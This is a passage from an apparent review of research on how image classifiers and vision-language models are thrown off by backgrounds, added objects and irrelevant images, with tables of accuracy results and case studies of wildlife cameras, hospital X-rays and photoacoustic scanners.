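The advantage of the ImageNet classifiers largely disappears or reverses in the new set. On the original easy photographs, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 and the CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B both score 85 percent. On the original hard photographs, the ImageNet model scores 75.0 percent and the CLIP model 70.6 percent. In the new set, the CLIP model is slightly behind on the easy photographs but leads on the hard ones, by 68.8 to 66.6 percent.

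Wang and colleagues expected this result, because models trained on different data should learn different spurious features. It supports their point that a test set designed for one kind of model can make another kind look more robust than it is. But it also means that neither set can show which kind of model is more robust in general.

Even on the original set, ImageNet classifiers don't do better in every comparison. ResNet-50 and the CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B score within a point of each other on both groups of photographs. The CLIP model whose score fell 6.6 points lost less than any of the 15 ImageNet classifiers tested. ImageNet classifiers also learned from labelled examples of these animals, while the CLIP models were given only the animals' names.

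### How much of the fall comes from the background?

The easy and hard photographs show different individual animals, so they may differ in more than background. For example, a flamingo standing in water has a different pose from one in flight. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to separate the effect of background from the effects of other differences by finding which part of each photograph produced the model's answer.

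They used CLIP's ViT-B/16, which divides an image into 196 patches. A clustering program sorts these into seven groups with similar features, so that one group might cover an animal's body and another the grass. The researchers then block the model's access to one group at a time and measure how much the similarity to the predicted label falls. If s is the original similarity and s(g) is the similarity with group g blocked, the weight of group g is

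w(g) = (s − s(g)) / (sum of these falls over all groups)

The weights form an importance map. Another program outlines the objects in the photograph, and the researchers call an error background-driven if the map overlaps more with the background than with the objects. For the remaining errors, they ask GPT-4o whether the predicted and correct classes look alike, as chimpanzees and siamangs do.

In a basic test, the maps identified the pixels important to CLIP better than maps from earlier methods did. CLIP's accuracy fell faster when the researchers replaced the pixels ranked most important with noise. The outlines also closely matched those drawn for an existing ImageNet collection, with an average overlap of 0.93.

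On CounterAnimal, CLIP misclassified 32.1 percent of the easy photographs and 46.6 percent of the hard ones. The background caused 6.2 percent of the errors in the easy group and 7.3 percent in the hard group, while about 60 percent of all errors were confusions between animals that look alike. Background-driven errors therefore affected about 2.0 percent of all easy photographs and 3.4 percent of all hard ones, which accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the groups.

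This method probably misses many errors that the background helped to cause. Suppose a photograph of a jaguar on grass has a similarity of 0.27 to "jaguar" and 0.28 to "cheetah". Blocking the animal lowers the similarity to "cheetah" by 0.10, and blocking the grass lowers it by 0.02. The animal gets 83 percent of the weight, so the method counts the error as a confusion between similar animals. But without the grass, "cheetah" would have scored 0.26 and the model might have answered "jaguar". The map shows which parts of the image raise the similarity to "cheetah", but the answer depends on the small difference between the two labels' scores. A background can also weaken the features of the animal itself, as Bersch and colleagues found, and this effect may not appear on the map.

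Irrelevant objects also cause undercounting. According to the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*, the outlines deliberately include distractors, such as a bucket near the animal. An error caused by the bucket therefore counts as object-driven, even though the bucket is irrelevant to the label.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, took a more direct approach. They replaced everything outside the animal with grey, cropped the picture to the animal and enlarged it. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the difference between easy and hard photographs shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The background may account for up to 6.5 points, or 43 percent of the difference, though enlarging the animals could explain some of that. The remaining 8.5 points suggest that the hard photographs are harder for other reasons too.

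Removing the background hardly changed the difference for two models trained on filtered data, one of them the DataComp-1B version of ViT-L/14. This is better evidence that filtering reduces dependence on the background than the smaller difference alone, because the remaining difference seems to come from the animals. Rubinstein and colleagues also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts an outline of the object as an extra input. Its difference fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but this result is less informative because the model still receives the background.

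### One object on twenty backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset, COVAR, that varies the background while keeping the object the same. They took 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 33 labels, including elephants, pretzels and submarines, and used an image-editing model to put each object on 20 backgrounds, such as a beach, a living room and a railway track. From each of the resulting 33,000 pictures, they made 11 more by changing the object's size, the viewpoint or the framing.

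CLIP's ViT-B/16 was 23.8 points less accurate on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs. The drop varied greatly by label, from little or nothing for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes to more than 50 points for slugs and water ouzels. Some of the drop may come from the editing. People rated the edited pictures 4.86 out of 5 on average for preserving the object, but there was no control in which the editing model redrew the original background. Li and colleagues found that such redrawing alone could lower a CLIP model's accuracy by almost 5 points.

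Background-driven errors made up 15.6 percent of the errors on these pictures, more than twice the share in CounterAnimal. Shrinking the object roughly doubled this share for most models. In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant on a railway track, but labelled the picture "freight car" when the elephant was smaller. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much as shrinking the object but barely raised the share of background-driven errors, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown.

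Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 models. The fourth column below multiplies the share of background-driven errors by the overall error rate, to show how common they are among all the pictures:

| Model and training data | Accuracy on new backgrounds (%) | Background-driven share of errors (%) | Background-driven errors, share of all pictures (%) | Background-driven share of errors, smaller objects (%) |
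|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9 | 14.0 | 7.3 | 38.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8 | 23.6 | 10.4 | 50.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 | 35.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2 | 15.7 | 5.9 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6 | 17.8 | 6.8 | 32.7 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, DFN-5B, larger images | 65.2 | 15.9 | 5.5 | 30.4 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 57.5 | 16.5 | 7.0 | 33.6 |
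| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, larger images | 64.9 | 20.3 | 7.1 | 39.3 |

The researchers conclude that carefully selected training data reduce dependence on the background, but their results are mixed. The ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B makes slightly fewer background-driven errors than the one trained on LAION-2B, but the ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp-1B makes more than the one trained on OpenAI's data. Model size matters less here than on CounterAnimal, since ViT-bigG/14 makes as many background-driven errors as ViT-L/14 when both are trained on LAION-2B.

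### Newer image encoders

SigLIP 2 is a newer family of models that also learn to match images with captions. In the table, its ViT-B/16 is 7.4 points more accurate than the first SigLIP, perhaps partly because it takes larger images, but background-driven errors are just as common.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, compared SigLIP 2 with CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures that place land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds. Without any training on the task, CLIP's accuracy on its worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 51.3 percent and SigLIP 2's was 50.9, about what guessing between two labels would achieve. Label names may explain part of these low scores. When Rubinstein and colleagues had CLIP choose among bird species and then sorted the species into land and water birds, even a CLIP ResNet-50 scored 72.9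 percent on its worst combination, and ViT-L/14 scored 83.6.

Zaazou and Thomas also examined how the models represent a scene. They pasted objects onto backgrounds to make 300,000 pictures, then compared the list of numbers a model produces for each picture with the sum of its lists for the object alone and the background alone. A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. SigLIP 2's ViT-B/16 averaged 0.91 and CLIP's 0.82, compared with 0.72 for an ImageNet-trained transformer of the same design and 0.66 for DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions. Zaazou and Thomas conclude that the background remains strongly present in SigLIP 2's output. The comparison between models is less certain, because models like CLIP produce lists that point in roughly similar directions for all natural images, which raises the score whatever the pictures show.

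## Are vision-language models that reason distracted too?

A reasoning vision-language model writes intermediate text, called a trace, before it answers. This could make it less sensitive to distractors, since it can use the trace to list the objects in a picture and identify the one the question is about. But the trace could also make it more sensitive, because anything the model writes about an irrelevant object becomes part of the text its answer depends on.

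*Do Reasoning Vision-Language Models Inversely Scale in Test-Time Compute?* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) introduced Idis (images with distractors), a dataset made by adding one to four objects to the 4,050 test photographs of ImageNet-9, the set used to measure the background gap. Each model had to choose which of the nine classes best described the main object. The 2026 revision, *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, adds visual mathematics problems.

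### Aligned, conflicting and irrelevant objects

Bae and colleagues sort distractors by how they relate to the correct label. A bird cage is an aligned distractor in a photograph of a bird, because cages often appear with birds, but a conflicting distractor in a photograph of a truck, because it is associated with a different class. Irrelevant distractors are not associated with any of the nine classes. They were an umbrella, a clock, a suitcase and a television, like the one beside the hummingbird.

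Each class has four associated objects, which GPT-5 suggested and people then filtered. Every object is aligned with its own class and conflicts with the other eight classes. So if conflicting objects do more harm than aligned ones, it is probably not because the objects themselves look strange.

To avoid the side effects of pasting, the researchers added the objects with an image-editing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. They told it to blend the objects into the scene without changing or covering the labelled one. They also included human checks, since an editing model doesn't always follow these instructions. Pasting gives better control over size, so they used it for a second set, Idis-manual, which has one distractor per picture.

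### More objects, but no more reasoning

The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen3-VL-Thinking, GLM-4.1V-Thinking, Intern-S1-mini and R1-OneVision. All four became less accurate as the number of objects rose from one to four. Conflicting objects did the most harm, and aligned ones did hardly any. The editing model made both sets of images, so damage from editing probably explains little of the difference.

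With four irrelevant objects, the results were in between. In a further experiment that varied the number of objects, however, accuracy stayed stable with irrelevant objects, such as a television, and fell noticeably only with conflicting ones, which suggest another of the available answers.

The order changed in the mathematics problems, where irrelevant objects did the most harm. The harm from each kind of distractor therefore depends on the task.

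The reasoning traces did not get consistently longer as objects were added. Qwen3-VL's traces averaged 397, 379, 371 and 361 tokens (words or pieces of words) with one, two, three and four distractors. In all four models, trace length changed by less than 10 percent, and the direction of the change varied.

Comparisons with the original photographs are less reliable because the originals are 224 pixels square and the edited versions are 1,024. In a separate test, Qwen3-VL generally wrote shorter traces and was more accurate when it received larger pictures. The higher resolution could therefore hide some of the accuracy lost to the first distractor, as well as any increase in trace length. It doesn't affect comparisons between one and four distractors.

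Idis-manual keeps the resolution fixed and varies the width of the pasted object:

| Model | Distractor 25% of picture width | 35% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 96.1 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 96.3 | 95.6 | 94.7 |
| Intern-S1-mini | 94.4 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| R1-OneVision | 92.9 | 91.7 | 88.3 |

Accuracy falls by only 1.6 to 4.6 points from the smallest to the largest distractor, but the number of errors rises by 43 to 65 percent. Some of these errors may come from the question, since a large added object can reasonably seem to be the main one. In one example from Idis, Qwen3-VL correctly classified a ray as a fish. After the editing model added a tyre, Qwen3-VL misidentified the ray as a sea slug in its trace, described the tyre as more prominent, and answered "vehicle".

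### Does reasoning make the errors worse?

Longer reasoning traces went with lower accuracy in every condition, including pictures without distractors. Bae and colleagues call this inverse scaling, but they note that it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes errors. A difficult picture could produce both a long trace and a wrong answer. When they stated a limit of 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens in the prompt, the traces became much longer than without a limit, but accuracy hardly changed, so length alone doesn't seem to be the problem.

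Comparing models with and without reasoning gives better evidence. The researchers did this on Waterbirds, the composite pictures of land and water birds introduced earlier. When the background matched the bird, reasoning changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The next table shows accuracy when the background conflicted with the bird:

| Model | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) | With reasoning and target-directed prompt (%) |
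|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 86.1 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| GLM-4.1V | 85.1 | 80.7 | 84.7 |
| Intern-S1-mini | 60.9 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL / R1-OneVision | 81.4 | 63.0 | 66.3 |

The first and last rows compare separately trained versions of a model, so training may explain part of those large differences. GLM-4.1V and Intern-S1-mini give a better estimate of the harm from reasoning itself, because the researchers turned reasoning off in the same network. The difference there was a little over 4 points.

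For example, in one trace, the model tentatively classified a bird flying over yellow flowers as a plover or similar shorebird, and classified shorebirds as waterbirds. It then based its final answer, "landbird", on the field.

The target-directed prompt tells the model to "think step by step based on the foreground bird's attributes". With this prompt, Qwen3-VL used the same bird's beak and wings as evidence and answered "waterbird". Accuracy rose by 1.8 to 4.0 points on pictures where the background conflicted with the bird, but only GLM-4.1V regained nearly all the accuracy it had lost, and it became 1.5 points less accurate when the background matched. The prompt needs no training, but someone has to know that the background is misleading.

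### What the traces mention

To explain how accuracy can fall without longer reasoning, Bae and colleagues counted the visual attributes mentioned in each trace. Another language model extracted phrases such as "long tail" or "tennis ball" and assigned each to one of the nine classes or to "other". The researchers then calculated

distractor share = attributes belonging to distractors / all attributes mentioned

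If a trace mentions three attributes of a fish and two of a tyre, the distractor share is 40 percent. Qwen3-VL's accuracy was above 97 percent when this share was below 20 percent, and close to zero when it was above 50 percent. As objects were added, the traces mentioned about the same number of attributes in total, but more of them described the distractors. Objects that covered more of the picture were also mentioned more often.

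Bae and colleagues conjecture that the models' answers largely follow these counts. However, a wrong answer can also raise the distractor share, because class names count as attributes. A trace that ends with the answer "vehicle" will contain that word and probably some reasons for choosing it. A high share could therefore result from the error rather than cause it.

The target-directed prompt offers some further support, since it reduced mentions of the surroundings and raised accuracy. But the instruction could have affected the answer in other ways.

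### Distracting text

Bae and colleagues also added irrelevant sentences to the prompts of mathematics problems. Unlike added objects, these sentences made the reasoning longer. As their number rose from one to four, Qwen3-VL's average trace grew from 2,558 to 3,181 words, and mentions of the distractors rose from 49 to 106 per trace. About 89 percent of the added words were in sentences that mentioned a distractor, or 41 percent if only the phrases about the distractor are counted.

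Only about a quarter of traces mentioned the visual distractors in these problems, whether there was one distractor or four. The number of mentions therefore can't explain any errors in the other three quarters.

Irrelevant text written inside the picture, called a typographic distractor, affected the models much as an added object did. The contrast therefore seems to depend on whether the distractor is in the prompt or the picture, not on whether it consists of words. Bae and colleagues suggest that a model can keep returning to text in the prompt and copy it into the reasoning trace, where it influences later steps, whereas the model may extract information from the picture mostly once.

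They tested this idea by measuring attention, the process by which a network updates each token using a weighted mix of other tokens. While Qwen3-VL wrote its trace, only about 2 percent of its attention went to the picture, whether the picture had one visual distractor or four. About 90 percent went to the trace itself. This fits the explanation, but information from the picture could already have passed into the text tokens, where the measurement would not detect it.

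### Adding irrelevant images

*Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of indirect influence. The researchers added whole images instead of objects, so the relevant image stayed the same. They took 9,052 multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks on counting, size, position and other basic visual skills. Each question needed one image, which they mixed with up to five others that could not be used to answer it. The three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answered without a reasoning trace.

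Every model answered each question several times with the options in different positions. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

| Model | No extra images | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80.5 | 76.8 | 74.6 | 73.0 | 67.4 |
| InternVL3 | 79.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 | 70.3 | 65.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 76.8 | 72.5 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 63.5 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 3.7 points with one extra image and 13.3 with five. The average fall would be about 19 points if an answer counted as correct only when the model got it right with every ordering of the options. Accuracy fell most, by 23 to 32 points, on questions about where objects were in relation to each other.

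Extra images also make the input longer, which could cause errors by itself. When Huynh and colleagues replaced the five irrelevant images with black ones of the same size, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. About three quarters of the original drop in accuracy therefore came from what the images showed.

Choosing the wrong image explains some of the errors. With five extra images, LLaVA-OneVision identified the relevant one only 26 to 34 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL did so at least 81 percent of the time on every benchmark, so most of its errors must have another cause.

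Telling Qwen2.5-VL which image to use recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 accuracy points it had lost. Huynh and colleagues take this as evidence that the other images interfere even when the prompt identifies the relevant one. But naming the image recovered more than half of the loss on size questions and about half on position questions, while accuracy fell further on the other three benchmarks. The new prompt also changed the instructions for giving an answer, which may have caused some of that further drop. With only one extra image, overall accuracy was lower when the prompt named the right image than when it didn't.

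Removing the other images gives clearer evidence. After Qwen2.5-VL had chosen the correct image, its accuracy returned to normal when it was given only that image and the ordinary prompt.

### How the extra images affect the answer

In these models, the question comes after the images, and its tokens take in information from the images through attention. The model then produces its answer at the last position in the prompt, where more than 90 percent of attention goes to text. An irrelevant image could therefore change the answer by changing how the model represents the question.

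Huynh and colleagues tested this by blocking particular connections in Qwen2.5-VL with five extra images. They did so in layers 9 to 17 of the 28 layers, numbered from zero. They examined 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly only without the extra images, and 4,118 that it answered correctly both with and without them:

| Blocked connection | Errors corrected (%) | Correct answers lost (%) |
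|---|---|---|
| From irrelevant images to all later text | 47 | 5 |
| From irrelevant images to the last position only | 3 | 2 |
| From irrelevant images to everything else | 56 | 5 |
| To each image from everything before it | 10 | 57 |

Blocking the connections from the irrelevant images to all later text corrected nearly as many errors as blocking all connections from those images. Blocking only their direct connection to the last position had almost no effect, so most of the interference seems to pass through the question and other text first. The same block corrected 19 percent of the errors when applied in the earlier layers and 7 percent when applied in the later ones.

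These experiments change how information flows inside the model, so they are better evidence of a cause than counts of words in a reasoning trace. They also identify a route that the attention measurements in Idis could have missed. But they cover only one model, which answers without reasoning. Objects in the same picture may also interfere with each other earlier, while the network is turning pixels into tokens.

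Huynh and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL to give similar answers with and without irrelevant images. With five irrelevant images added, the share of questions it answered correctly under every ordering of the options rose from 51 to 67 percent. Most of the gain could be achieved with ordinary training on the same examples, which raised the share to 64 percent.

### Larger and newer models

Results from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters may not apply to the strongest models. Bae and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash, a proprietary model with an adjustable reasoning budget. Its accuracy was lower in longer traces, and the amount of harm again depended on the kind of distractor. Even for traces of similar length, accuracy was lower with the high budget than with the low one. This is stronger evidence against extra reasoning than the failed attempts to control the open models through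 prompts, but only for this task.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, included two other proprietary models. They used an image-editing model to add true but irrelevant information to pictures from mathematics, chart and general-knowledge questions. People kept 506 of the edited pictures after checking that the correct answer had not changed:

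| Model | Original pictures (%) | With distractor (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, without reasoning | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| MMR1, reasoning version of Qwen2.5-VL | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 |
| OpenVLThinker, reasoning version of Qwen2.5-VL | 82.2 | 69.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, without reasoning | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 |
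| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 3.6 |

All six reasoning models that Sun and colleagues tested lost more accuracy from irrelevant information than the models they were built from. But when images were blurred, noisy or similarly damaged, the reasoning models mostly failed on the same ones as the original models. Learning to reason seems to have made the models easier to distract, but not much worse at handling poor images.

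GPT-5's fall of 3.6 points corresponds to about 18 questions. It is smaller than GPT-4o's but similar to that of Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a much smaller open model, so model size doesn't reliably predict how far a model's score will fall. The rates also don't show how often an ordinary stray object would cause an error, because the researchers allowed distractors designed to suggest a wrong answer.

Frontier models still make basic visual errors in more recent tests, though these tests don't isolate the effect of distractors. On the 85 questions of *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which include counting faces and separate regions, people averaged 96.1 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 10.6 percent, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 percent. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

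The best models do much better on the simpler tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which has 544 text and image questions in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4 percent (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

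Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. More reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. This fits the results from smaller models, where a longer reasoning trace did not make up for errors in reading the picture.

The 73 percent is a share of errors, not an error rate. The exam also overstates how often models fail on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. A model could get this wrong by missing the steam, miscounting the mugs or including one from the background. To measure distraction, a tester would have to remove any background mugs and ask the same question again.

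## Does sensitivity in these tests predict failure on new data?

If adding a television to pictures changes a classifier's answers, that alone doesn't show that the classifier will fail in use, where different things will surround the objects it has to name. For the result to predict failure, televisions, or other things with the same effect, must also be more common in the new pictures than in the familiar ones. The edited pictures must resemble the new ones closely enough to cause the same errors. And the errors must come from the television itself, not from the cut edges around it, a flower hidden behind it or a scoring rule that treats "television" as wrong.

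An object that does lower accuracy may still appear too rarely to matter. In the earlier invented example, the television itself lowered accuracy by about 5 points. If televisions appear in one new photograph in 100, they will lower overall accuracy by only 0.05 points. A background that also lowers accuracy by 5 points but appears in half of the new photographs will lower overall accuracy by 2.5 points.

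A classifier can also do well on varied backgrounds in a test but much worse on real photographs. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated pictures of household objects on hundreds of backgrounds. CLIP's ViT-L/14 named the object correctly in 95.8 percent of these pictures, but in 66.9 percent of the real photographs in ObjectNet.

### Effective robustness

The experiment in which students copied CLIP's features compared networks by effective robustness, because classifiers that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on shifted data too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models to see how closely the two accuracies are related. Among ordinary models, accuracy on standard photographs explained nearly all of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95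 percent of it on ObjectNet.

They defined effective robustness as follows:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on familiar data)

Here β(x) is the expected accuracy on shifted data for an ordinary model with accuracy x on familiar data. Taori and colleagues estimated it by rescaling accuracies to stretch out differences near 0 and 100 percent, then fitting a line to the results of 78 models that had no special training for robustness.

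In their example, one model scores 80 percent on familiar data and 75 on shifted data, while another scores 90 and 76. The second does slightly better on the shifted data but loses 14 points instead of 5. Suppose, to use invented baselines, that ordinary models with the same accuracies on familiar data would score 68 and 80 percent on the shifted data. The first model then has an effective robustness of +7 points, and the second has −4.

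A model with positive effective robustness can still be less accurate on new data than an ordinary model. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50s among them were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50, because adversarial training had lowered their accuracy overall.

Stronger classifiers tend to do better on both background tests and shifted data, so the two scores would be correlated even if dependence on backgrounds caused none of the failures. A useful test score therefore has to predict which of two models with the same accuracy on familiar data will do worse on new data. Such models can differ. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that two CLIP models did much better on every natural shift it tested than would be expected of ordinary models with the same accuracy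 on familiar data.

### Photographs without the usual cue

*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) studied 15 ImageNet labels with unusually strong spurious features, including "ski", "snorkel" and "howler monkey". For each label, crowd workers had judged all five of a network's most important features to be spurious. The dataset has 19,097 training photographs and 750 test photographs, with outlines of the labelled objects.

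The researchers first removed the objects by editing. They used two networks whose last layer they had retrained to choose among the 15 labels, so guessing would give about 7 percent:

| Network | Original (%) | Object greyed out (%) | Box around object greyed out (%) | Box covered with nearby background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, a small transformer | 96.8 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.3 | 75.9 | 69.4 | 67.4 |

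Even when DeiT had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, it gave the missing object's label more than half the time.

To find photographs in which the spurious cue was naturally weak, they then ranked the photographs for each label by the strength of the five spurious features. High-ranked photographs of skis show snow and skiers, while low-ranked ones don't. A standard ResNet-50 was significantly less accurate on the low-ranked photographs, which included snorkels without people or water and howler monkeys without trees.

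Editing artefacts can't explain this drop, so it is better evidence of failure on real photographs than the results with missing objects. But a photograph of skis without snow may be harder to classify for other reasons, such as an unusual angle. The ranking also includes the training photographs, whose labels were used to train a standard network, so the drop could be larger on new photographs. Too few networks were tested to tell whether those that depend more on snow lose more accuracy when it is missing.

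### Wildlife cameras at new sites

The wildlife-camera experiment comes closer to actual use, because biologists want to train a classifier at a few sites and use it at others. Beery and colleagues found that the error rate rose from 19 percent at familiar sites to 41 percent at new ones.

To rule out other explanations, the researchers chose the new sites at random and trained and tested on alternate days, so that seasonal changes would affect both sets equally. Adding more photographs of the familiar sites helped only a little. On pictures cropped to the animals, accuracy at new sites was 80.6 percent with a quarter of the training images, 83.0 percent with half and 83.4 percent with all of them. The researchers estimated that a species would need about 10,000 training examples to reach the same error rate at new sites that 500 gave at familiar ones.

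A classifier can easily learn the background when the camera never moves. Each site had its own mix of species, so a particular bush could become evidence for "coyote". Cropping the pictures cut the increase in errors from 22 points to 11, which suggests that the wider scene caused up to half of it. This is a rough estimate, because cropping also makes the animal larger. Some of the remaining errors seem to have little to do with the surroundings. In one cropped picture, the classifier labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose "raccoon" with confidence 0.84.

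Pasting unrelated objects into the pictures would probably not have revealed this problem, because the new sites differed in their whole scenery, lighting and sometimes camera type. A better test would be to paste animals from one site onto empty frames from another, which are easy to get because wind often triggers the cameras. This would measure the effect of the background, but not of new poses or distances.

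*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) attributes the sometimes catastrophic loss of accuracy in new regions to both changed backgrounds and species missing from the classifier's training data. Tests that edit images of familiar animals cannot reveal the second problem. *WildIng* (2026) studies the shift between regions using the American photographs together with ones from the Serengeti.

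### X-rays from another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well pneumonia detectors work at hospitals that did not supply their training data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured each detector by its AUC, the share of pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without in which the X-ray with pneumonia gets the higher score.

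A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on those from Indiana. The first score was a misleadingly high measure of how well the network detected pneumonia, because about 34 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 percent of NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, with no other information, would give an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital couldn't help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The network therefore did no worse in Indiana than within either hospital.

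To see whether learning to recognise the hospital does actual harm, the researchers built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Five percent of the patients in each dataset had pneumonia, but the split between hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai (%) | Pneumonia rate at NIH (%) | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
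| 9 | 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks trained on hospitals with unequal pneumonia rates did better on X-rays from those hospitals and worse on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana scores are uncertain by about 0.09 either way, since only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but we would expect this pattern if the networks had used the hospital as evidence for the disease.

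An added-object test might have caught part of this fault. Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of those from NIH and Mount Sinai. It had learned to detect the metal token described earlier, among other things. A tester could copy the token from a Mount Sinai X-ray onto one from NIH and check whether a pneumonia detector's score rises. But the tester would first have to suspect the token, since adding an unrelated object such as a television wouldn't test for it. A detector that ignored the token could also recognise the hospital from other parts of the image. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent confidence.

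Some of these cues are hard to anticipate. A network could also tell, without error, whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department. The researchers noticed only afterwards that the emergency department's scanners stored their images with inverted colours.

### Scanners that leave a fingerprint

In photoacoustic imaging, a scanner sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied images of 142 healthy people and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the legs. The images came from two scanners of the same model.

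Each scanner left its own pattern of noise and streaks. The researchers corrected the visible defects, but a network could still identify the scanner with an AUC of 1.0. On patches of tissue only 3 millimetres square, its AUC was 0.98 with images at several wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one.

Bender and colleagues then trained networks to detect the disease, using groups of 96 people and controlling how many patients came from each scanner. In one group, three quarters of the patients came from one scanner and three quarters of the healthy people from the other. That classifier did well only on test data with the same imbalance or a stronger one, and its score fell steadily as the imbalance weakened or reversed. A classifier trained on balanced data performed about equally well on all the test sets. When every patient came from one scanner and every healthy person from the other, the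 classifier's answers depended entirely on the scanner.

An added-object test would have missed this fault because the fingerprint is spread through the image rather than contained in an object. Comparing the scanners' error rates would reveal it, since a biased classifier misses more patients on one scanner and raises more false alarms on the other. The fault appeared in a controlled experiment, though, not in clinical use. The two scanners were also different versions of the same model, so identical scanners might be harder to tell apart.

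### Do test scores predict failures across many models?

These cases show that classifiers can fail on new data because they depend on something irrelevant. To find out whether a test can predict such failures, researchers need to compare many models' scores on the test with their accuracy under natural shifts.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones on ImageNet-9. It measured each network's background gap, which is the accuracy lost when an object's background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class. Of the ten networks trained against attacks that limit the total change to an image (the square root of the sum of squared changes), nine had larger gaps than the ordinary networks. Of the ten trained against attacks that limit the change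 to any single pixel, five did. The paper's explanation for the first group is that an attacker has to spread a limited total change more thinly if the network uses the background as well as the object.

The adversarially trained networks also did worse on ObjectNet than their ImageNet accuracy seemed to predict, but not on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and similar damage to the whole picture. One would expect this pattern if relying on backgrounds caused the extra errors.

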